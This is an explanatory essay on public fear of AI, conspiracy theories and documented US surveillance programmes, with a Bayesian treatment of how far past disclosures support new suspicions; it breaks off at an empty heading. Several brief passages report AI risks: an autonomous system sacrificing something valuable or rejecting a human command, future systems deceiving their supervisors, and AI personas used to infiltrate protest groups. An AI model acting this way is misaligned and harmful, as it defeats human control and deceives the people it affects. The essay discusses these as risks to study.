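# Public Fear of AI, Conspiracy Theories and Surveillance Disclosures

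## Conspiracies, conspiracy theories and fear of AI

Some people fear losing their jobs to artificial intelligence (AI), and some think that governments and technology companies already use it in secret to watch and steer the population. The second belief has some basis in history. Governments have practised mass surveillance, which is the collection of data on large numbers of people who are not individually suspected of anything, and have hidden or denied it until documents revealed it. In June 2013, newspapers began publishing files that Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), had copied from its systems. The files showed, among other things, that the agency was collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk.

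A disclosure here means the publication of documents or testimony proving the existence of a programme that its operators had kept secret or denied. People who repeat a disclosure tend to add to it, making an extended claim, which starts from the disclosure but goes beyond what it shows. For example, the phone records the NSA collected contained the numbers, times and lengths of calls, but not what the callers said. Concluding from these records that the NSA recorded every conversation in the country is an extended claim. Such a claim may still be true, but it needs separate evidence.

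### Conspiracy, theory, belief and mentality

*What Are Conspiracy Theories?* (Douglas and Sutton, 2023), a review of the psychological research, defines a conspiracy as a secret, coordinated effort by at least two actors to bring something about. This definition is broad enough to include a surprise birthday party. A more serious example is COINTELPRO, the programme under which the FBI secretly watched and sabotaged American political organisations, including civil rights groups, from 1956 to 1971. The programme became public after burglars stole files from a small FBI office in Pennsylvania and sent them to the press.

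A conspiracy theory is a claim that a conspiracy has happened or is happening. *Belief in conspiracy theories* (van Prooijen and Douglas, 2018) gives the example of the allegation that secret services routinely violate privacy laws. It places this allegation at the plausible end of the range, far from the claim that the earth is flat.

A conspiracy belief is a person's acceptance of a particular conspiracy theory. For example, a man might be convinced that his phone company passes his location to an intelligence agency, under an agreement that both deny, so that the agency can harass dissidents. This is a conspiracy belief whether or not the agreement exists.

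Conspiracy mentality is a general readiness to explain events by secret plots, and psychologists measure it separately from belief in any single theory. *Measuring Individual Differences in Generic Beliefs in Conspiracy Theories Across Cultures* (Bruder, Haffke and colleagues, 2013) proposed a questionnaire of five statements, one of which concerns surveillance: "I think that government agencies closely monitor all citizens." Respondents rated how likely each statement was to be true, from 0 (certainly not) to 10 (certain). Respondents to the English version gave the surveillance statement an average rating of 3.90, the lowest of the five. The statement that many very important things happen without the public ever hearing of them averaged 8.00. The paper appeared on 30 April 2013, five weeks before the first Snowden story. After the Snowden disclosures that summer, a high rating on the surveillance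 statement could reflect either a suspicious temperament or knowledge of the news.

### Why the term cannot mean "false theory"

In everyday speech, "conspiracy theory" is often just a dismissive name for a bad idea. People reserve the label for ideas they reject, as Douglas and Sutton report, and may call their own views "conspiracy facts". A definition that required falsehood would formalise this habit and be hard to apply to surveillance cases. Someone who claimed in 1970 that the FBI was sabotaging civil rights organisations was right, but the FBI was working hard to hide it. Under that definition, a listener would have had to uncover the truth before deciding whether the claim was a conspiracy theory.

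Most researchers avoid defining conspiracy theories by the quality of the evidence or reasoning behind them. In *How conspiracy theories are defined*, Nefes, Martínez Escobar and González-Albo (2026) collected 107 definitions from the academic literature and found that 97 make no claim about either. Douglas and Sutton add that psychologists have reason to avoid such claims because they have no privileged access to the facts about an alleged plot, and their methods cannot establish whether it happened.

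This does not make conspiracy theories likely to be true. A secret plot leaves less evidence than a committee that keeps minutes, so a theory about a plot usually has less evidence to support it. The theory also has to explain why nobody has talked, which gets harder with every extra conspirator and every passing year. For such reasons, Douglas and Sutton hold that conspiracy theories as a class are more likely to be false than other beliefs. Van Prooijen and Douglas go further and say that the vast majority of conspiracy theories that people have believed through history were false. Philosophers disagree about whether that record justifies a presumption against new ones.

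Definitions of a conspiracy theory that don't depend on whether it is true still differ in other ways. *Injustice Without Evidence* (Van Prooijen, 2021) defines a conspiracy theory as a belief that explains events by a group secretly colluding for malevolent ends. This definition has five parts: a pattern of cause and effect, deliberate agency, a group, a threat, and secrecy. Douglas and Sutton define it as the belief that at least two actors have secretly worked together towards some result, and that what they did is "of public interest but not public knowledge". Harm follows from their definition, since a plot that must be hidden from the public to succeed is generally one the public would stop. *What is so special about conspiracy theories?* (Nera and Schöpfer, 2023) makes deception central, defining a conspiracy theory as the idea that the public is being pervasively deceived so that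 some group can pursue a harmful, self-serving agenda.

Under the first two definitions, a theory can stop being a conspiracy theory, which causes trouble here. Van Prooijen defines conspiracy theories as unproven allegations, so once a plot is exposed it is an actual conspiracy and no longer a "theory". Douglas and Sutton's test is public knowledge. They don't count the belief that al-Qaeda secretly organised the attacks of 11 September 2001 as a conspiracy theory, because the public generally accepts it, but they do count the belief that Mossad organised them. They concede that the line is fuzzy, since nobody can say how many people must be convinced, or how firmly.

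On either account, the claim that the NSA was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk was a conspiracy theory in May 2013 but no longer one by the autumn, though the claim had not changed. Worse, if a claim stops being a conspiracy theory once it is proven, then no conspiracy theory can ever turn out to be true, by definition. From here on, "conspiracy theory" therefore means an explanation of events by a secret plot of powerful actors with harmful aims, whether or not it is true. Benjamin Dow (2026), in The Skeptic's *Don't let reasonable fear about AI's harms slip into another form of conspiracy theories*, uses almost the same wording and also allows that a conspiracy theory may be true.

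That definition is narrower than the academic norm. Secrecy appears in 72% of the definitions that Nefes and colleagues examined, but power in only 41% and malevolence in 36%. Requiring harm excludes stories of benign plots, such as the Turkish accounts they mention in which a "deep state" secretly protects the political order. This matters little for AI, because in the theories in circulation, governments, large companies or the machines themselves are always accused of something bad. But the harm requirement creates a lasting difficulty with surveillance, because documents can show that a programme was secret and that several organisations ran it together, but show its purpose much less reliably. American officials described the phone-records programme as a defence against terrorism, and a reader can accept every leaked page as genuine and still dispute whether it reveals a plot against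 the public.

### Ordinary fears, suspicion and belief in a plot

Most fear of AI doesn't involve a conspiracy. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) compared the views of 330 Americans, matched to the population by age, sex, ethnicity and political leaning, with the published views of 100 people whom Time magazine had listed as the most influential in AI. Fear of AI getting out of control stood out among the public, while the influential people talked more about regulation.

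Each of the common fears about AI could come true without a conspiracy. An employer who replaces clerks with software wants lower costs and will usually boast about it to shareholders. An app that sells its users' locations may do so under terms they accepted without reading. Misuse takes only one criminal, such as a fraudster who uses AI to imitate a relative's voice on the phone, and the company that built the tool may object to this as much as anyone. On loss of control, *Suspicious of AI?* (Zhao, van Prooijen and colleagues, 2025) describes how an autonomous system with a fixed goal may sacrifice something valuable to reach it, or even reject a human command. This could happen without anyone intending it, and the system's makers would be among those harmed.

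Set a fear of this sort beside the corresponding conspiracy theory:

- AI may let governments learn far more about their citizens than the citizens would ever agree to.
- Governments and AI companies have secretly agreed to use AI to learn everything about citizens, so that they can crush opposition.

The second sentence adds secrecy, coordination and ill intent, so assessing it requires different evidence. Facts about what the technology can do and what the law allows help assess the first sentence but do little to settle the second, which requires facts about who made a particular agreement, when, and for what purpose. Dow gives a parallel example from the job market, where worry about unemployment turns into the belief that companies are building AI to eliminate jobs so that citizens will depend on a state-paid basic income.

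An AI conspiracy belief is the belief that people secretly use AI to control or harm the public, or that AI itself is secretly doing so. Zhao and colleagues also distinguish between human and machine culprits. One of their survey statements about machine culprits reads "AI intentionally collects human information in order to monitor and control humanity". Such beliefs are easy to confuse with the fear of losing control of AI, and the two overlap, since some researchers worry that future systems might deceive the people supervising them. But someone who warns that a system could come to deceive its supervisors, and that this should be tested for, is describing a risk, not alleging that AI is already running a hidden campaign against humanity.

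Suspicion lies between fear and belief. A suspicious person thinks somebody may be hiding something but has no settled story about it. Van Prooijen makes a similar point about distrust, which he describes as a wish to avoid being vulnerable to a person or group, so that one can distrust a company without accusing it of anything in particular. Dow worries about conspiracy theories and wants people to resist them, but still calls it reasonable to suspect AI companies of withholding information or serving themselves.

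Thielmann notes in *On the interplay of (dis)trust, conspiracy beliefs, and populism* that liberal political theory treats some distrust as necessary vigilance against abuses of power. She suggests that distrust may no longer serve this purpose in established democracies, where courts, checks and balances and public accountability already guard against such abuses. The phone-records surveillance programme is an awkward example for that view, because a court had approved it and congressional committees knew about it, yet the public still learned of it from a leak.

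Psychologists usually explain conspiracy beliefs by unmet needs. In the account that Douglas and Sutton summarise, people turn to conspiracy theories when they lack understanding and certainty, when they feel unsafe or powerless, and when they want to belong and to think well of themselves and their group. *Reasons to Believe* (Biddlestone, Green and colleagues, 2024) pooled 279 studies with 137,406 participants and found correlations of 0.14 for the need for understanding and certainty and 0.16 for each of the other two kinds of need, with weaker effects in experiments. A correlation of 0.16 accounts for less than 3% of the differences between people. *Does Lower Psychological Need Satisfaction Foster Conspiracy Belief?* (Albath, Greifeneder and colleagues, 2024) followed New Zealand adults over four annual surveys. When people's sense of control or belonging fell, their conspiracy belief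 tended to rise slightly afterwards, as the theory predicts, but it also rose after they came to find more meaning in their lives, which the theory does not predict. These tendencies across large groups cannot show whether a given belief is false. An anxious, lonely man who believed in early 2013 that the NSA was collecting his phone records may have believed it because he was anxious and lonely, but the NSA was in fact collecting them.

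### Oversight bodies and legitimacy

An AI oversight body is an institution that tests, audits or regulates AI developers or the state's own use of AI. Examples include the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, and a data protection authority that inspects a police force's facial recognition system. In the second case, the body is part of the state it is checking.

Such bodies depend on legitimacy, the public's acceptance that an institution has the right to decide, even when a decision is unwelcome. A driver who thinks a fine is unjust but pays it because the court was entitled to impose it is granting the court legitimacy. Legitimacy differs from trust, which Thielmann defines as positive expectations about what others intend and will do, together with a willingness to be vulnerable to their actions. The same driver might accept the court's authority but have a low opinion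 of the judge. In practice the two are linked, and Thielmann argues that falling political trust leaves room for conspiracy theories and other beliefs that challenge the legitimacy of institutions. She finds better evidence that low trust leads to conspiracy beliefs than that such beliefs lower trust.

Conspiracy beliefs are a more serious problem for an oversight body than ordinary disagreement. People who think a regulator is too lenient can accept its rulings while they campaign for stricter rules. But if they believe the regulator is part of the conspiracy, they have no reason to accept any of its rulings and will see a clean audit as part of the cover-up.

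## What surveillance disclosures have proved, and what AI adds

In January 1975 the US Senate set up a committee under Senator Frank Church to investigate US intelligence agencies. The Church Committee read internal files and questioned officials under oath, and its 1976 reports are still the main official record of what the agencies had secretly done to Americans. For the years after 2001, the record comes largely from Snowden's files and the inquiries that followed. Both records confirmed suspicions that officials had dismissed, but people can easily overstate what either proved.

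### COINTELPRO

COINTELPRO was short for "counterintelligence program", because the FBI was using techniques on Americans that it had developed against foreign agents. The Church Committee's *Supplementary Detailed Staff Reports on Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) list five programmes, aimed at the Communist Party (1956–71), the Socialist Workers Party (1961–69), "white hate groups" (1964–71), "black nationalist hate groups" (1967–71) and the New Left (1968–71). The FBI defined these categories loosely. It filed Martin Luther King's nonviolent Southern Christian Leadership Conference under black nationalist hate groups, and the supervisor of the New Left programme could define his target only as "more or less an attitude".

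The Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) describes the tactics. Agents sent anonymous letters to break up marriages and get people sacked. They falsely labelled members of violent groups as informers, which exposed those members to attack. In one letter, they told the leader of a Chicago street gang that the Black Panthers had a "hit" out for him, hoping he would retaliate. The FBI used wiretaps against King, which Attorney General Robert Kennedy initially approved, and hid microphones in his hotel rooms at least 16 times. It then mailed him a recording from those rooms, with a note that King and his advisers read as a threat to release the recording unless he killed himself.

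The man who ran the FBI's intelligence division for ten years testified that he had never heard anyone, himself included, ask whether a course of action was lawful. Little of this reached a court at the time. The results were also poor by the FBI's own standards. Between 1960 and 1974 it conducted more than 500,000 investigations of people and groups it classed as "subversive", and prosecutors brought no cases under the main laws against planning or advocating the overthrow of the government.

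COINTELPRO's planners put its purpose in writing. They wrote of "neutralizing" King, and in one memo they recommended more interviews with New Left activists "to enhance the paranoia endemic in these circles". Activists who suspected that the FBI was everywhere therefore believed, in part, what the FBI wanted them to believe. Even with these files, the Church Committee conceded that it was sometimes hard to prove that the FBI had caused a particular target's misfortunes. An activist who lost a job in 1969 might have lost it because of an anonymous FBI letter or for some ordinary reason.

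### The telegrams and the watch lists

The NSA's early programmes collected far more information but made less use of it. The Church Committee's *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans* describes Operation SHAMROCK, in which three telegraph companies handed over copies of international telegrams from August 1945 to May 1975, first to an Army agency and later to the NSA. RCA Global and ITT World Communications gave access to virtually all the international telegrams they carried for Americans, while Western Union International mostly supplied only the messages of foreign targets. The companies' lawyers had warned in 1945 that the arrangement would be illegal in peacetime, but the companies went ahead after asking the government to protect them from lawsuits.

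The NSA searched this traffic, and international phone calls, for names on watch lists. Between 1967 and 1973 the lists for civil disturbances included about 1,200 Americans, most of them supplied by the FBI. Officials wanted to know whether foreign governments were directing the antiwar and civil rights movements. The NSA sent other agencies about 2,000 reports, and the committee found no evidence of significant foreign control. In 1969 the agency codenamed the work MINARET and ordered staff to keep the NSA's name off the reports. It guarded this material more closely than its most sensitive foreign intelligence. Since most of the messages were personal and innocuous, the committee concluded that the agency did so because they involved Americans.

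The NSA had no charter from Congress and worked under secret executive directives. Its general counsel argued that the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, did not apply when the agency intercepted Americans' international messages for foreign intelligence. No court had ruled on that argument, because nobody outside knew enough to sue. In October 1973 the Attorney General told the NSA that the watch lists were of "questionable legality", and the agency stopped targeting Americans by name.

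The NSA did confine itself to links with at least one end abroad, and its internal policy forbade intercepting communications wholly within the United States. The Church Committee therefore proved that the NSA had read Americans' overseas messages for political reasons, but not that it had tapped their domestic calls. Congress responded in 1978 with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which created a special court to approve intelligence wiretaps inside the country.

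### Phone records under Section 215

That court, whose proceedings are secret, later approved the phone-records programme that Snowden exposed. A week after the first story, thirteen senators asked the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent five-member agency in the executive branch, to investigate. The board published its findings in *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014).

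Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act allowed the FBI to obtain business records relevant to an investigation. The NSA used it to collect nearly all the call records of certain American phone companies every day, including records of purely domestic calls, and kept them for five years. The collection had begun in late 2001 on the president's authorisation alone, and the FISA court first approved it under Section 215 in May 2006. No judge on that court wrote an opinion explaining why the programme was legal until August 2013, almost three months after the leak.

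Before an analyst could search the database for a phone number, one of 22 designated officials had to find a reasonable suspicion that the number was associated with terrorism. The analyst could then retrieve every number in contact with it, every number in contact with those, and one further round of contacts. If each phone had been in touch with 100 others and no contacts overlapped, a single approved number would lead to just over a million others.

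Three of the Board's five members concluded that Section 215 did not authorise the NSA to collect these records. The records had no connection to a specific investigation when the NSA collected them, and the majority thought the records of a whole nation could be "relevant" only if the word had no limits. The law covered records a company already held, but the NSA was demanding new ones daily. The law also named the FBI, not the NSA, as the collector. The other two members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, disagreed with the majority's reading of the law.

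The Board found no threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years, the programme had arguably helped to identify one previously unknown terrorism suspect, who was not planning an attack. But the Board also found no evidence of bad faith, or that anyone at the NSA was using the records to harass or blackmail people. It attributed the rule-breaking to the system's size and complexity.

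Appeals courts agreed with the majority about the statute. In *ACLU v. Clapper* (2015), the Second Circuit held that Section 215 did not permit bulk collection. Within weeks, Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended the NSA's bulk programme and left the records with the phone companies. In *United States v. Moalin* (2020), the Ninth Circuit held that the programme had violated FISA and may have violated the Constitution, though it upheld the defendants' convictions.

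### PRISM and Section 702

Section 702 of FISA, which Congress added in 2008, concerns the content of communications. The target must be a foreigner whom the government reasonably believes to be abroad, and no judge approves individual targets. Newspapers called the programme PRISM, but the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board says that is properly the name of the database that holds the messages. The first stories, following the wording of a leaked slide, also said that the NSA had direct access to the servers of the big internet companies, which the companies denied. According to Fortune (2023), the government compels a provider such as Google to hand over a particular person's communications.

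The NSA also collects messages from Americans who communicate with its foreign targets. If a target in Karachi emails a cousin in Chicago, the NSA gets the cousin's replies too. The government calls this incidental collection, and Fortune notes that the agencies keep no count of it, so nobody knows how many Americans it affects. The FBI can then search the collected messages for an American's name. The ACLU (2023), a civil liberties group, put the number of FBI searches for Americans at close to five million between 2019 and 2022, which may include repeated searches for the same person.

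In 2014 the Board found the core of the Section 702 programme lawful and valuable. Reason's *Government Watchdog Calls Out Dangers in Section 702 Surveillance* (2023) quotes the Board's 2023 report as finding "significant privacy and civil liberties risks", above all from searches for Americans. According to The Washington Times (2023), all five members still thought the programme valuable, but two refused to sign the report. The majority wanted the FBI and other agencies to show a court probable cause before searching for an American.

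A later report by the Board's staff was more favourable. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog, welcomed it as a strong case for renewal because the staff had learned of several threats to life and infrastructure that searches for Americans had helped stop. President Trump had dismissed the Board's three Democratic members in January 2025, so the two reports do not carry the same authority. They also measure different things, since a search tool can help stop a few attacks and still return nothing useful in the great majority of searches.

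Courts have ruled more favourably on Section 702 than on the phone-records programme. In *United States v. Hasbajrami* (2019), the Second Circuit accepted incidental collection but held that searching the results for an American needed its own justification under the Fourth Amendment. A district judge then ruled, in a decision released in January 2025, that the FBI's searches in that case had required a warrant. Congress has struggled with the same question. ABC News' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026) reported that efforts to extend the law had failed, with members of both parties opposed, and it was due to lapse on 12 June 2026. McDaniel (2026), in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*, explained that a lapse would not stop collection at once, because the court's yearly authorisation would remain in force until it ran out and companies would still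 have to comply.

The table sets the earlier suspicions against the record.

| What sceptics had alleged | What the documents proved | What they did not prove |
|---|---|---|
| The FBI was spying on civil rights and antiwar groups and sabotaging them. | It did both for years, against lawful groups as well as violent ones, and wrote down its aim of "neutralizing" people (Church Committee). | That the FBI caused any particular activist's divorce, sacking or arrest where no file records it. |
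| The government was reading Americans' private messages. | The NSA obtained millions of international telegrams and searched international traffic for about 1,200 Americans on civil disturbance lists (Church Committee). | That the NSA intercepted calls or telegrams wholly within the United States. |
| The NSA was collecting ordinary Americans' phone records. | It collected most Americans' call records daily, without an adequate legal basis (Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board). | That it recorded the conversations under this programme, or used the records to blackmail or harass people. |
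| The NSA was reading everyone's email with the internet companies' help. | Companies had to hand over the messages of foreign targets, including those exchanged with Americans, and the FBI searched the results for Americans. | That the NSA could read any user's messages at will. The number of Americans affected is unknown. |

Much of the public believed something between the middle and right-hand columns. The Pew Research Center's *How Americans have viewed government surveillance and privacy since Snowden leaks* (2018) summarises surveys in which 27% of Americans thought the government had listened to their calls or read their emails. The leaked documents do not support the claim that this happened to more than a quarter of the population. It could well be true of someone with relatives or clients abroad, who would have almost no way of finding out.

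### What AI changes

For most of this history, agencies could collect far more than their staff could read. NSA analysts reviewed about 150,000 SHAMROCK telegrams a month in the program's later years. At a minute each, that is 2,500 hours of work, or about 16 people employed full time. Speech takes much longer to review, because an hour of it takes an hour to hear. If a million people each spend ten minutes a day on the phone, listening to all of it would occupy more than 20,000 people on eight-hour shifts. Watching people in person takes even more labor, and that was how the FBI mostly worked. In a sample of its domestic intelligence cases, the Church Committee found informants in 83% and electronic surveillance in only 5%.

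So the agencies used filters, with MINARET picking out messages by name and the phone-records programme starting from an approved number. Such filters find only what someone already knows to look for, and most people's messages go unread. Phone records were an exception because they were already tables of numbers and times, which a computer could sort without understanding them. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board warned that such records can reveal intimate details of a person's life even without the content of any conversation. For example, a record of a call to a suicide hotline at two in the morning suggests that the caller may have been in crisis.

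AI extends that kind of automatic sorting to material that used to need a human reader. Speech recognition turns calls into searchable text. Face recognition turns a photograph of a crowd into a list of probable names, if the agency has reference pictures to compare. Other software links records from different sources. *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* (Ball, 2026) gives the example of a person who once connected an anonymous TikTok account to a shop for a discount, which may have tied that account to a real name and a home address. A language model can then summarise everything under that name, or search a million people's messages for those who sound likely to join a protest. Keyword searches could never find such people well, because people planning a protest may not use the word.

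Ball, who worked on the Snowden stories for the *Guardian*, argues that AI removes an accidental protection. In 2013 the NSA had more data than it could analyse, and the best success it could show Congress was catching an $8,500 donation to the Somali group al-Shabab. The philosopher Seth Lazar tells him that individual rights now survive through "the good fortune of incompetence". An earlier survey of the field, *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022), likewise describes the spread of AI surveillance as greatly increasing what states know about the people within their borders and how much power they have over them.

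The phone-records programme is a weaker example than Ball suggests. The Board found that it largely duplicated what the FBI was already learning by other means, and did not blame its poor results on a shortage of analysts. Analysing the records faster would not have removed that duplication. Terrorists are also rare, so even a system with a low error rate could flag far more innocent people than terrorists. If it wrongly flagged one innocent person in a thousand, it would flag 300,000 in a population of 300 million, and someone would have to check them all.

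But this objection applies to an agency that wants to identify terrorists accurately. An agency that wanted to frighten protesters could tolerate many errors, as the FBI did under COINTELPRO. It would also be looking for something common, such as attendance at meetings, which people discuss openly and which leaves plenty of data. Cheap analysis may therefore help political surveillance more than it helps counterterrorism. In either case, the state still needs access to the data, which encryption can block, and officers to act on the results.

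### Current uses and the dispute over Claude

Government agencies' purchases of commercial data are well documented, and neither the agencies nor their critics dispute that they happen. In a report declassified in June 2023, a panel advising the Director of National Intelligence described the purchases and warned that the data on sale could expose sensitive details about nearly anyone. The Supreme Court held in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) that police generally need a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company. Agencies have taken the view that they don't need a warrant to buy similar data from a broker. Civil liberties groups call such purchases a way around the Constitution.

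Immigration enforcement offers the clearest examples of the tools in use. In April 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) gave the data company Palantir a contract worth about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, a system to help it choose whom to deport and track departures. ICE officers also carry a phone app, Mobile Fortify, that compares a stranger's face with government photographs. Local police search networks of cameras that read number plates, such as Flock's. Ball says these networks are spreading and make it easier to pursue individuals. All these systems are separate and have separate legal rules. Some people allege that officials have joined them into a single file on every resident, but the existence of the systems does not prove this.

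In February 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, quarreled openly over domestic surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the law had fallen behind the technology, since the government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant and AI can assemble them into a picture of a person's whole life. The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which it said was already illegal, and that a supplier should not decide how the military uses what it buys. Anthropic would not give way. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, and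 Anthropic sued.

The two sides were partly arguing about different things. If "mass surveillance" means intercepting Americans' calls without a warrant, the Pentagon could fairly say that the law already forbids it. Amodei was worried about analysis of data that the government can lawfully buy, which a promise to obey the law does not rule out. The public record shows that the Pentagon refused a contractual ban, but not that it was running or planning a programme that the ban would have stopped. The claim that "the Pentagon punished a company for refusing to spy on Americans" extends beyond that record and would need evidence of such a programme.

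Ball opens with a scenario that goes further, in which the FBI runs hundreds of AI personas, each with months of posting history, that talk their way into the private chat groups where people organise protests. Before a march begins, the government has the protesters' messages and has loaded their faces into its recognition systems. Ball calls this a near-future hypothetical but argues that all the technology for it already exists. A small version is on the market. In April 2025, 404 Media and *Wired* reported that police in Arizona had bought AI personas from Massive Blue, a company whose sample characters included a college protester. They also reported that the product had not yet led to any known arrests.

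## How far one proven secret supports belief in another

The government's lies about surveillance are a reason to check what it says about AI, just as an auditor who catches a company falsifying one account has reason to check the others. A common argument goes further and concludes that the government must be lying about AI. But "lying about AI" could mean anything from hiding a face-recognition contract to planning to enslave the population, and the record of surveillance supports some of these suspicions much better than others.

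### Two claims and one disclosure

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change someone's confidence in a claim. It is simplest in terms of odds. Odds of 1:4 on a claim mean one chance that it is true for every four that it is false, which is a probability of one in five. The rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

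The prior odds are the odds before the evidence arrives, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. For a claim H and evidence E, the rule in symbols is:

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)]

If the evidence is equally likely either way, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay where they were.

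The 2013 disclosure that the NSA was secretly collecting phone records could be offered as evidence for two claims. The narrow claim is that the agency runs other collections it has not disclosed. The sweeping claim is that governments and companies are building AI to subdue the population. The numbers that follow are illustrative.

Suppose someone gives the narrow claim prior odds of 1:4 and thinks the disclosure is five times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The posterior odds are 5:4, so the probability rises from 20% to about 56%. Suppose the same person gives the sweeping claim of an AI plot prior odds of 1:99 and a likelihood ratio of 3. The posterior odds are 3:99, so the probability rises from 1% to about 3%. Anyone who then takes the plot a little more seriously is reasoning correctly, though it is still very unlikely.

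Most of the difference comes from the prior odds. If the likelihood ratios were swapped, the narrow claim would reach 43% and the sweeping one just under 5%. The narrow claim requires only that an agency whose job is to collect information secretly does more of it, while the sweeping claim requires several things to be true together. Perhaps there is one chance in five that governments and rival companies are secretly coordinating their work on AI, one in five that such a group would aim at control rather than money or military advantage, and one in four that it would want to subdue the whole population and not just some enemy. Multiplying these gives one chance in a hundred, or odds of 1:99.

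The likelihood ratio depends on how well other explanations account for the same evidence. The lawyers, budget and secret court that made one secret programme possible could support several, so it would be a little odd for an agency to have only one. But an agency afraid of another terrorist attack might well collect phone records whether or not anyone was planning to subdue the population with AI, so a ratio of 3 for the sweeping claim is generous.

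Many disclosures support the sweeping claim much more strongly than one does only if each adds something new. Five that did, each with a ratio of 3, would multiply the odds by 243 and raise the claim's probability from 1% to 71%. But COINTELPRO, the telegrams and the phone records mostly support the same conclusion, that American agencies will secretly watch citizens when they think security requires it. Someone who already accepts this should expect more such disclosures with or without an AI plot, so the next one has a ratio close to 1. Evidence about purpose, such as minutes of a meeting or testimony from an engineer whose managers had explained what the system was for, would raise the odds far more.

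Learning that an agency has lied has a separate effect, because it makes the agency's denials weaker evidence. Suppose a person used to think that the NSA would always deny a programme that did not exist, but would deny a real one only half the time. A denial would then halve the odds that an alleged programme exists, from 1:4 to 1:8. Once the person learns that the NSA routinely denies real programmes, its denial should make no difference, and the odds return to 1:4. They don't rise above that, because the NSA would also deny a programme that did not exist.

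The NSA's conduct is good evidence about the NSA but weaker evidence about an AI company, which has different staff and different aims. The one solid link is that the phone and internet companies were complying with secret legal orders, and an AI company could receive such orders too. That supports a suspicion about what the government might compel a company to hand over, but it is weak evidence about why the company built its product.

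Bayes' rule does not determine which prior odds a person should start from. Someone who started with odds of 1:4 on the sweeping claim would reach 43% on the same evidence, with no arithmetic error. The rule does require a person's beliefs to be consistent, so that nobody is more confident of an elaborate plot than of one of its parts. In *Still very much dead and alive*, Miani, Cruz and Lewandowsky (2026) use departures from such rules to measure how incoherent people's conspiracy beliefs are.

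### Whether conspiracy theories deserve distrust as a class

Philosophers have argued about starting odds for decades, mostly without using numbers. Generalists hold that people can judge conspiracy theories as a class and should distrust them, while particularists hold that people have to examine each theory and its evidence. Joel Buenting and Jason Taylor introduced this distinction in 2010, according to Dentith and Tsapos, who add that particularism has become the dominant view among philosophers working on the subject.

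Generalists can draw on Karl Popper, who attacked what he called the conspiracy theory of society, the idea that some powerful group planned whatever happens. He objected that plans rarely work as intended. *A Bibliography and Brief History of the Philosophy of Conspiracy Theories* (Hagen, 2022) recounts Charles Pigden's reply that few people believe anything so extreme and that the argument has no force against more modest theories. COINTELPRO supports Pigden's reply, because the FBI did conspire against Martin Luther King even though it failed to "neutralize" his movement, much as Popper would have expected.

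The American law professors Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule argued more narrowly in 2009 that officials in an open society, with a free press and competing branches of government, find it hard to keep a large secret for long. If so, a theory that has gone unconfirmed for years is probably false. This reasoning fits many theories but works badly for those about intelligence agencies. The United States was an open society, yet telegraph companies handed over telegrams for nearly thirty years, and the phone-records programme ran for eleven years before Snowden. Coady, in *Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule on Conspiracy Theories*, also accuses them of using "conspiracy theory" in more than one sense, which lets them treat the whole class as false, unjustified and harmful.

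Quassim Cassam, another generalist, focuses on the believers. Dentith (2022), an opponent of Cassam, writes in *Suspicious conspiracy theories* that Cassam regards conspiracy theories as bizarre, attributes belief in them to gullibility, and has little interest in weighing the evidence for each. But a believer's gullibility, loneliness or anxiety does not show that the theory is false.

Generalists have a better argument from the track record. If most past conspiracy theories were false, a new one should start with low odds. But those odds depend on which past theories are counted, and a class that includes both lizard rulers and illegal wiretaps gives a poor estimate for either. Allegations that American intelligence agencies were secretly collecting citizens' messages have a respectable record of proving true, and a new one might reasonably start at about 1:4. Allegations that a hidden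 group is directing a whole technology to enslave humanity have no such record. Dentith and Lee Basham, another particularist, argue that the history of real conspiracies can help to justify a theory about the present, but this holds mostly for theories that resemble the confirmed ones.

Particularists don't have to treat every theory as equally promising. Dentith names four features that make a theory suspicious. It may have survived years of investigation without gaining evidence, repeat a story that has failed before, or clash with nearly everything people know about the world. It may also describe a plot whose members have much to gain and little to lose by exposing it, which Pigden calls "defectibility". Dentith considers any of these a reason to investigate other things first, but holds that only an investigation can justify strong suspicion.

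Dentith's example of defectibility is Snowden, who supposedly gained more than he lost by disclosing secrets. He lost his career and his home and has lived in Russia ever since, so this is true only if a clear conscience counts for a great deal. Outsiders can rarely weigh such gains and losses for somebody else, which limits what they can infer from defectibility. It still counts against the AI plot, because an engineer with proof that several companies were building AI to subdue the public would find newspapers, politicians and foreign governments eager to have it.

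Since both sides make such concessions, it isn't clear how much they still disagree about. Thorpe and Kallestrup argue in *Genuine Generalism* that the current dispute is merely verbal, and that each side is right given what it means by "conspiracy theory". In *Subcategory Generalism about Conspiracy Theories*, Noordhof (2025) defends a compromise in which four features count against any conspiracy theory that has them, though he thinks particularists cannot accept even this. Dentith and Pigden (2026) reply to milder generalists that a version of generalism weak enough to be true is too weak to justify dismissing theories without examining them. They seem right about dismissal, because a low starting probability is a reason to ask for strong evidence, and someone who then refuses to look at the evidence is no longer using Bayes' rule.

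### How a theory outgrows its evidence

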